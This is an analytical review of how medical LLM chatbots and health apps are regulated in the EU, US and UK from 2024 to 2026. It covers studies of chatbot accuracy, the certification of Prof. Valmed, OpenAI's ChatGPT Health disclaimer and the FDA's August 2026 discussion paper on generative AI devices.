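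The trial does not show that chatbots are more dangerous than what people already use. Chatbot users did about as well as people with a search engine at deciding whether and how urgently to seek care, the decision that matters most for safety, and regulators do not treat search engines as medical devices. The participants were also acting out illnesses they did not have, and the models were from 2024.

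A larger study of people with real symptoms suggests that a chatbot's accuracy depends heavily on its design. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) at Google randomised 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on the company's Gemini model. One version let the user lead the conversation, much as a general-purpose chatbot does. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot followed the standard questions doctors learn or chose its own.

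Clinicians checked the chatbot's top five suggestions for 517 participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. The suggestions included that diagnosis more often than lists that other clinicians wrote from the same transcripts (odds ratio 2.56). The comparison is somewhat unfair to those clinicians, who couldn't ask their own questions. Only about 9% of all participants reported a diagnosis, and the study by Breda and colleagues had no group without a chatbot.

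The two studies are compatible because Google's team scored the chatbot's list and Bean's team scored what people concluded. A patient may still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct list. Both results support assessing the whole product, including how it questions its users, rather than the underlying LLM. Premarket review can do that if the product is legally a device.

### From enforcement to a middle ground

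In 2024 Gilbert shifted his focus from what the law required to how authorities were enforcing it. With Freyer, Wiest and Kather he published *A future role for health applications of large language models* in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The EKFZ for Digital Health summarised the paper as an urgent call to enforce existing rules, and warned that continued hesitation endangered both users and the future of medical LLMs. Gilbert conceded that regulators needed better methods for evaluating these products, but he wanted them to act in the meantime against clear cases of unsafe apps already on sale.

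In their January 2025 paper, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert gave 16 examples of unapproved LLM health applications. They found them by searching the Google, Apple and OpenAI stores on 7 November 2024, along with the wider web and their own files. Eleven were for the public and five for professionals. Six came from OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers customised versions of ChatGPT, although most LLM providers' terms restricted using their models for medical advice.

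They looked more closely at Health Tracker: BP Monitor, the app with the GPT-4 "AI Doctor". It had ranked among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps in the five largest EU countries, and users rated it 4.4 out of 5. Each question used up credits, a game-like feature that they thought encouraged people to rely on the app too much. Two reviewers played patients in three invented cases, and two physicians judged the replies against clinical knowledge and guidelines.

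They found the advice inappropriate in all three cases. The app told the traveller with signs of a blood clot in the lung to rest and take light exercise for jet lag. Another patient reported chest pain that got worse on the stairs. The chatbot identified a possible heart problem but suggested making an appointment with a cardiologist, when the patient needed immediate care. The third user carried a gene that had caused a sister's fatal cancer and wrote about not being able to go on. The chatbot missed the signs of a mental health crisis, replying that it could not give medical advice and recommending a healthcare professional.

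The three cases show that a popular app could miss textbook emergencies. The maker of an approved device would have had to look for such failures before sale. But because there were only three cases and the researchers designed them themselves, they can't show how often the app gave dangerous advice. The researchers also did not put the same cases to a doctor or a rival product.

Freyer and colleagues did not conclude that regulators should simply apply the old rules to everything. They proposed a "middle ground" between letting harmful products onto the market and having no approved products at all. Several of their suggestions concern how a product reaches the market:

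- In a regulatory sandbox, developers test a product under relaxed rules while the regulator works out its guidance. A "living laboratory" does something similar in real-world conditions.
- A voluntary alternative pathway would let a maker choose a more flexible route designed for digital products, or stay with a standard one such as the American 510(k). Several regulators had proposed such routes, and Britain had run a pilot.
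- Regulators could use enforcement discretion for LLM health applications that pose little or no risk.

They also recommended prospective, blinded trials for products that need clinical evidence, and answers that cite clinical guidelines. Hospitals could run models on their own computers to keep patient data in-house. Users would need training to question what an LLM tells them, though that is more realistic for hospital staff than for people who download an app.

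This position is softer than requiring approval, since enforcement discretion would leave some products that are legally devices on sale without it. The proposals are also unfinished, because Freyer and colleagues did not settle what evidence the alternative pathway would require. If that pathway is easier, most makers will choose it, and the protection of patients will depend on its evidence requirements.

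Sandboxes and new pathways do little about developers who ignore the rules. Freyer and colleagues wanted regulators to use their existing powers against such developers and app stores to remove unsafe products. They argued that the new rules and enforcement belong together, because regulators are unlikely to act against bad actors unless the public and politicians have confidence in the law. However, authorities could also put off enforcement until the new rules are ready. Freyer and colleagues recognised the danger of delay and urged that the negotiations not take too long.

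### Therapy by another name

In December 2025 Gilbert and Freyer, with Max Ostermann, Gerrik Verhees and Kather, applied the argument to chatbots that people use for mental health support. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* cites documented harms, including suicides, and LLMs that imitate therapy without any oversight. The paper argues that if an LLM provides therapy-like functions, authorities should regulate it as a medical device, with standards for safety, transparency and accountability. As the title suggests, calling the product a companion or a wellness tool should not change this.

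The case for regulating chatbots by what they do, rather than by how their makers label them, is stronger for therapy chatbots than for a chatbot that answers an occasional question about a rash. Therapy consists largely of conversation, so a chatbot that imitates it already does much of what a therapist does. Hauglid and Mahler noted in 2023 that providers often described consumer chatbots as informational or non-medical to avoid device law. However, the EU definition still depends on the maker's stated purpose, so the argument is mainly about what the law should be.

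Even if authorities accepted it, the problem Hauglid and Mahler raised with the risk classes would remain, because a therapy chatbot in class I would still not need an outside audit.

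## Certified products, consumer health chatbots and regulators, 2025 to 2026

### Prof. Valmed

In early April 2025 Gilbert told Grätzel von Grätz (2025) that he still knew of no approved medical device built on an LLM. The article, *Medical technology*, appeared in the magazine of the German technology association VDE. Nine days later VDE announced in *Medical co-pilot* (2025) that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed, an LLM tool that helps clinicians with diagnosis and treatment, as a class IIb device. VDE had an interest in the news because it had advised the company behind Prof. Valmed on certification and had co-founded the testing hub that built the software.

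Prof. Valmed uses retrieval-augmented generation and gives references with its answers. Its curated database holds clinical guidelines, documents from regulators, medical society publications and clinical studies. Its LLM seems to be an ordinary one, since Fraser (2026) identified it in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

The design is close to that of the imaginary MedGPT, which Harvey and Pogose had not expected to comply soon. In July 2025, Harvey hailed Prof. Valmed as the world's first LLM to be cleared as a medical device. He was writing for Hardian Health, which had hosted a webinar with the chief executive and a co-founder of the company that makes Prof. Valmed.

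The certificate shows that an LLM product can pass the EU's device rules, contrary to the claim that none could, at least for software that answers clinicians' questions from a curated library. It also casts doubt on Hardian Health's prediction that approval would have to wait for a model with full development records. Either the company obtained such records for its LLM, or the notified body accepted evidence about the finished product instead. Other developers would benefit from knowing which, but the methods and results of the certification tests were not public when independent researchers examined the product.

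In *Evaluating the First CE-Marked LLM-Based Chatbot for Evidence-Based Neurology*, the Düsseldorf neurologists Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) report putting 130 questions to Prof. Valmed in June 2025, four times each. The questions came from American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Half asked for facts and half described a case. By the most common rating for each question, Prof. Valmed answered 99 correctly (76.2%), 19 inaccurately and nine wrongly. "Wrong" covered answers that missed the point as well as incorrect, very incomplete or potentially dangerous ones. It refused the other three questions, all on diagnosing brain death, which may reflect a deliberate safety measure. For 17 questions, the rating varied between repetitions.

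Sixteen other LLM set-ups had answered the same questions in earlier studies. Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of them, none of which had to keep to trusted sources. It did significantly worse than only one, a reasoning model from Perplexity that could search just two neurology websites. That comparison is a little unfair to Prof. Valmed, because one of the websites belongs to the academy whose guidelines supplied the answers. But the questions were already public, so the training data behind Prof. Valmed may have included them.

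Overall, the certified product, Prof. Valmed, performed about as well as ordinary commercial tools, and two smaller comparisons had similar results. On rheumatology cases, it was slightly less accurate than a GPT-5 model and OpenEvidence, another medical LLM tool. It scored slightly higher than its comparators on multiple sclerosis exam questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

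Kirschner and her colleagues concluded that a CE mark shows conformity with the regulation, not superior performance, which is a fair reading of the law. The mark does bring a duty to keep monitoring the product, whereas nobody has to investigate when an unregulated rival gives bad answers. Kirschner and her colleagues also suspected that certification makes it harder to adopt newer models, so a certified product could fall behind uncertified ones.

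At least one more company has had an LLM product certified. According to Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified*, a notified body certified the company's coding assistant, which is part of its clinical documentation software. Tandem Health believes this is only the second LLM product to obtain a class II certificate. Both products have a narrow purpose and are meant for professionals, as one would expect from Gilbert's four requests of developers.

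### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

Prof. Valmed's maker accepted that it was selling a medical device. OpenAI took the opposite position in January 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that draws on health records its users upload. The company said the product would help users understand medical concepts and test results, prepare for appointments and explore healthcare and wellness options, but was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

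In May 2026 Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard Law School's health law centre, and Alex Peile, a law student there, argued in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that the disclaimer should not count for much. A product can be a device because of just one of its functions, so offering help with wellness does not exempt ChatGPT Health if it also diagnoses. They also relied on the FDA's broad view of what counts as evidence of intended use. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, and Martin and Peile assumed that people would use the new product to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a cough or a worrying blemish. They argued that if OpenAI has not built in safeguards against this, the omission is a design feature and therefore evidence of intent.

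Martin and Peile are right that OpenAI's knowledge counts as evidence, although it is not proof. Their inference from missing safeguards is weaker, because a company that fails to prevent a use has not necessarily designed its product for that use. They also relied on OpenAI's advertisements not mentioning safeguards, and did not report testing whether the chatbot declines to diagnose. They wanted the FDA to be obliged to act, but the agency can exercise enforcement discretion even when a product is plainly a device.

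OpenAI's promise to help with test results may be better evidence for Gilbert's case than anything the company left out. Explaining what a ferritin test measures is education, but telling a user, based on their records, that a low result probably means iron deficiency is close to diagnosis. A company that advertises help with test results can hardly claim it didn't foresee such answers.

There is still a reasonable case for accepting the disclaimer. American courts have usually relied on promotional claims, and OpenAI promoted several uses that are valuable without any diagnosis, such as preparing for an appointment. If foreseeable medical use were enough to make a product a medical device, it would be hard to explain why search engines are not devices too. The disclaimer would carry more weight in the EU, but the promise about test results would too.

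Martin and Peile, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, pointed out that chatbot answers based on a user's own records look like a reliable application of medical knowledge, but their accuracy still depends on how well the user describes the symptoms. In Bean and colleagues' trial, many participants did leave out important details. Martin and Peile added that people who struggle to pay for a doctor have a financial reason to believe a chatbot that wrongly reassures them.

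A viewpoint in *JAMA Internal Medicine* had already gone further in November 2025. According to Dattani's summary in *From Software to Practitioner* (2025), it concluded that general-purpose LLMs in clinical use probably already meet the definition of a device but remain largely unregulated. That is close to the broad reading of Gilbert's title. However, the viewpoint proposed licences like those for clinicians, which it presented as more agile than device regulation.

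### What the FDA allowed by September 2026

Commercial chatbots were still outside the FDA's remit in September 2026, when MedTech Dive reviewed the agency's plans. The FDA had by then authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none used generative AI, which produces text or images. A few generative products had a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners were each developing software to interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report, and Modella AI had a tool for analysing pathology images and clinical data.

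Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most companies were concentrating on functions that don't trigger device rules, such as administrative tools, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. The FDA has since loosened some limits on which digital products qualify for its wellness exemption, but according to Levy Friedman it has not changed how it regulates AI software that counts as a device. Companies therefore have another reason to describe a health chatbot as a wellness product.

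Through its TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), the FDA also exempts participating companies from the requirement for premarket authorisation while they collect data from real-world use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through telephone calls with an AI voice agent.

TEMPO resembles the living laboratories that Freyer and colleagues recommended in January 2025. It also fits the argument of Gilbert's group about therapy bots, because a company needs an exemption only if its product would otherwise require authorisation. The FDA seems to accept that AI therapy can be a medical device when a company openly offers it as treatment. A general-purpose chatbot that people use for therapy stays outside both the pilot and the ordinary rules. Experts raised concerns about this kind of use at an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, according to MedTech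 Dive.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with 26 questions for the public. Many in the industry had expected draft guidance. On the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency said it was not changing policy or taking a position on whether its existing legal powers would cover the ideas in the paper.

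The FDA proposed judging risk by what the software does and what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. Lenz (2026) explained in *Regulating a Moving Target*, an article for a blog on FDA law, that the proposal has four levels of activity. Software may give information without directing anyone, direct a person towards an action, act under a health professional's supervision, or act on its own. The consequences of an error range from limited to severe. A chatbot that tells a patient to double tonight's insulin dose would therefore carry much more risk than one that explains what insulin does.

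A conversation can move from the first kind of answer to the second within a few messages. The FDA asked how its framework should handle that, along with software that decides whether a patient needs more urgent care. According to Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI enabled medical device oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, the agency was considering both missed and unnecessary referrals. A chatbot that fails to send someone to hospital may delay necessary treatment, and one that sends too many people causes anxiety, burdens hospitals and eventually loses its users' trust.

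The FDA also said that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make the instruction less directive. This concerns the risk of a product that is already a device, so it doesn't decide the dispute over ChatGPT Health. But it suggests that the agency would pay more attention to what such a chatbot tells people than to the disclaimers around it.

For premarket review, the FDA suggested a "competency-based" assessment, loosely inspired by the way doctors qualify. It would have two parts. Benchmarking would test the device on reusable sets of questions or cases, to measure its clinical knowledge, analytic ability and safety. Clinical confirmation would then look for problems that benchmarks miss. Lenz listed several possible methods:

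- running the device on past inputs from real patients;
- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside normal care without influencing it;
- conversations with people trained to play patients;
- having clinicians judge the device's answers;
- prospective studies.

Some of these methods would miss a failure that Bean and colleagues found, in which people drew the wrong conclusions from correct suggestions. Shadow deployment and tests on past inputs can't reveal it, because no user acts on the answers. A convincing study of a consumer product would need to have ordinary people use the device and then decide what to do.

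Lenz thought the two parts amounted to verification and validation, which device makers already do under those names. Makers have to decide in advance what counts as an acceptable result, and she saw a more basic gap in that the FDA did not discuss how to do this for software that gives varied answers and may keep changing. The agency also asked for advice on sample sizes.

Another proposal concerns companies that build on someone else's LLM. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about it in a "foundation model device master file", and device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a drug company buying gel capsules from a supplier, who can show the recipe to the FDA while keeping it secret from the drug company.

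Such files would help with the missing development records that worried Hardian Health and the MHRA in 2023, if model developers choose to submit them. They would not amount to approval of the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. A file also would not stop a supplier from changing its model, and the FDA asked what contracts or technical controls could help device makers respond to such changes.

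The FDA's most consequential question was whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of answers and watch for declining performance. This would make approval easier to get for products with too many possible uses to test in advance, but more of their errors would be discovered in patients. Lenz doubted that the agency would do this, because earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar exchange and, in her experience, the device centre had been reluctant to make it.

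The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which functions make an LLM product a device, the question at the centre of Gilbert's argument. The law firm Covington called this a critical omission in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and noted that the FDA did not connect its risk levels to classes I, II and III. The agency published a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019 and took years to issue the main guidance, so Covington warned that formal policy could again be months or years away.

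### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

Provider groups mainly wanted technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that a tool's maker is best placed to evaluate it, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Providers gain if liability falls on somebody else, but the argument has merit when a doctor has no access to the model, its training data or its test results. That lack of access also limits how much protection to expect from the 2023 recommendation that a health professional make the final decision. The American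 Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

Business groups were more concerned about where the FDA would draw boundaries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supported the two-part view of risk but wanted the FDA to decide first whether each software function is a device. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples because two companies might otherwise describe similar products differently. It also warned that sharp lines between categories would encourage companies to design products to avoid certain categories instead of reducing risk.

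On testing, the Chamber came close to Gilbert's call for specific benchmarks. It rejected broad claims of "competency" and preferred testing a device on the specific tasks its maker intends it to perform.

The Chamber's objection to treating patient-facing software as riskier by default is less persuasive, because it compares two different tasks. The Chamber correctly argued that a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. But for the same task, a patient is less likely than a doctor to notice a mistake. A maker could overcome a presumption of higher risk by testing its product with real users.

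Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more FDA oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Under the present definition of a medical device, the FDA would need evidence other than marketing to do that.

### European Union and United Kingdom

In Europe, makers of medical LLMs must also comply with the AI Act. Grätzel von Grätz wrote in April 2025 that the Act treats AI software in class IIa or above under the Medical Device Regulation as high-risk. Prof. Valmed is therefore high-risk, but the gap that Hauglid and Mahler found in the draft law for class I products remained.

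Companies that already make medical software will find much of the AI Act familiar, including its rules on risk management, quality management and labelling. The new duties concern data governance and automated monitoring of how the system functions. The Act also applies to hospitals that use the software, which must implement human supervision on site. Thorsten Prinz, a device specialist at VDE, described safety under the Act as a joint task of manufacturers and operators.

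Prinz expected the Act to allow limited changes to software already on the market. For example, a maker could retrain an algorithm on a hospital's own data if a notified body had approved the plan in advance. He ruled out certification for a chatbot that suggests treatments while learning from its users without such control.

Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, had been working since the end of 2024 to establish a route to approval for LLM-based devices. At its February 2026 workshop, it was still collecting opinions on which products should count as devices.

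Gilbert told Grätzel von Grätz that he feared Europe would be left behind. He said several LLM products that would be medical devices in the EU were already in use in the US, where the decision-support exemption makes this easier. The best known was Glass Health, which uses patient records to make specific treatment suggestions. His emphasis had changed markedly since 2023, when his group argued that the exemption could not cover LLMs. The FDA may not have enforced its criteria, so Glass Health's presence on the market doesn't disprove that argument. But European companies were still paying for certification while American competitors sold similar software without it.
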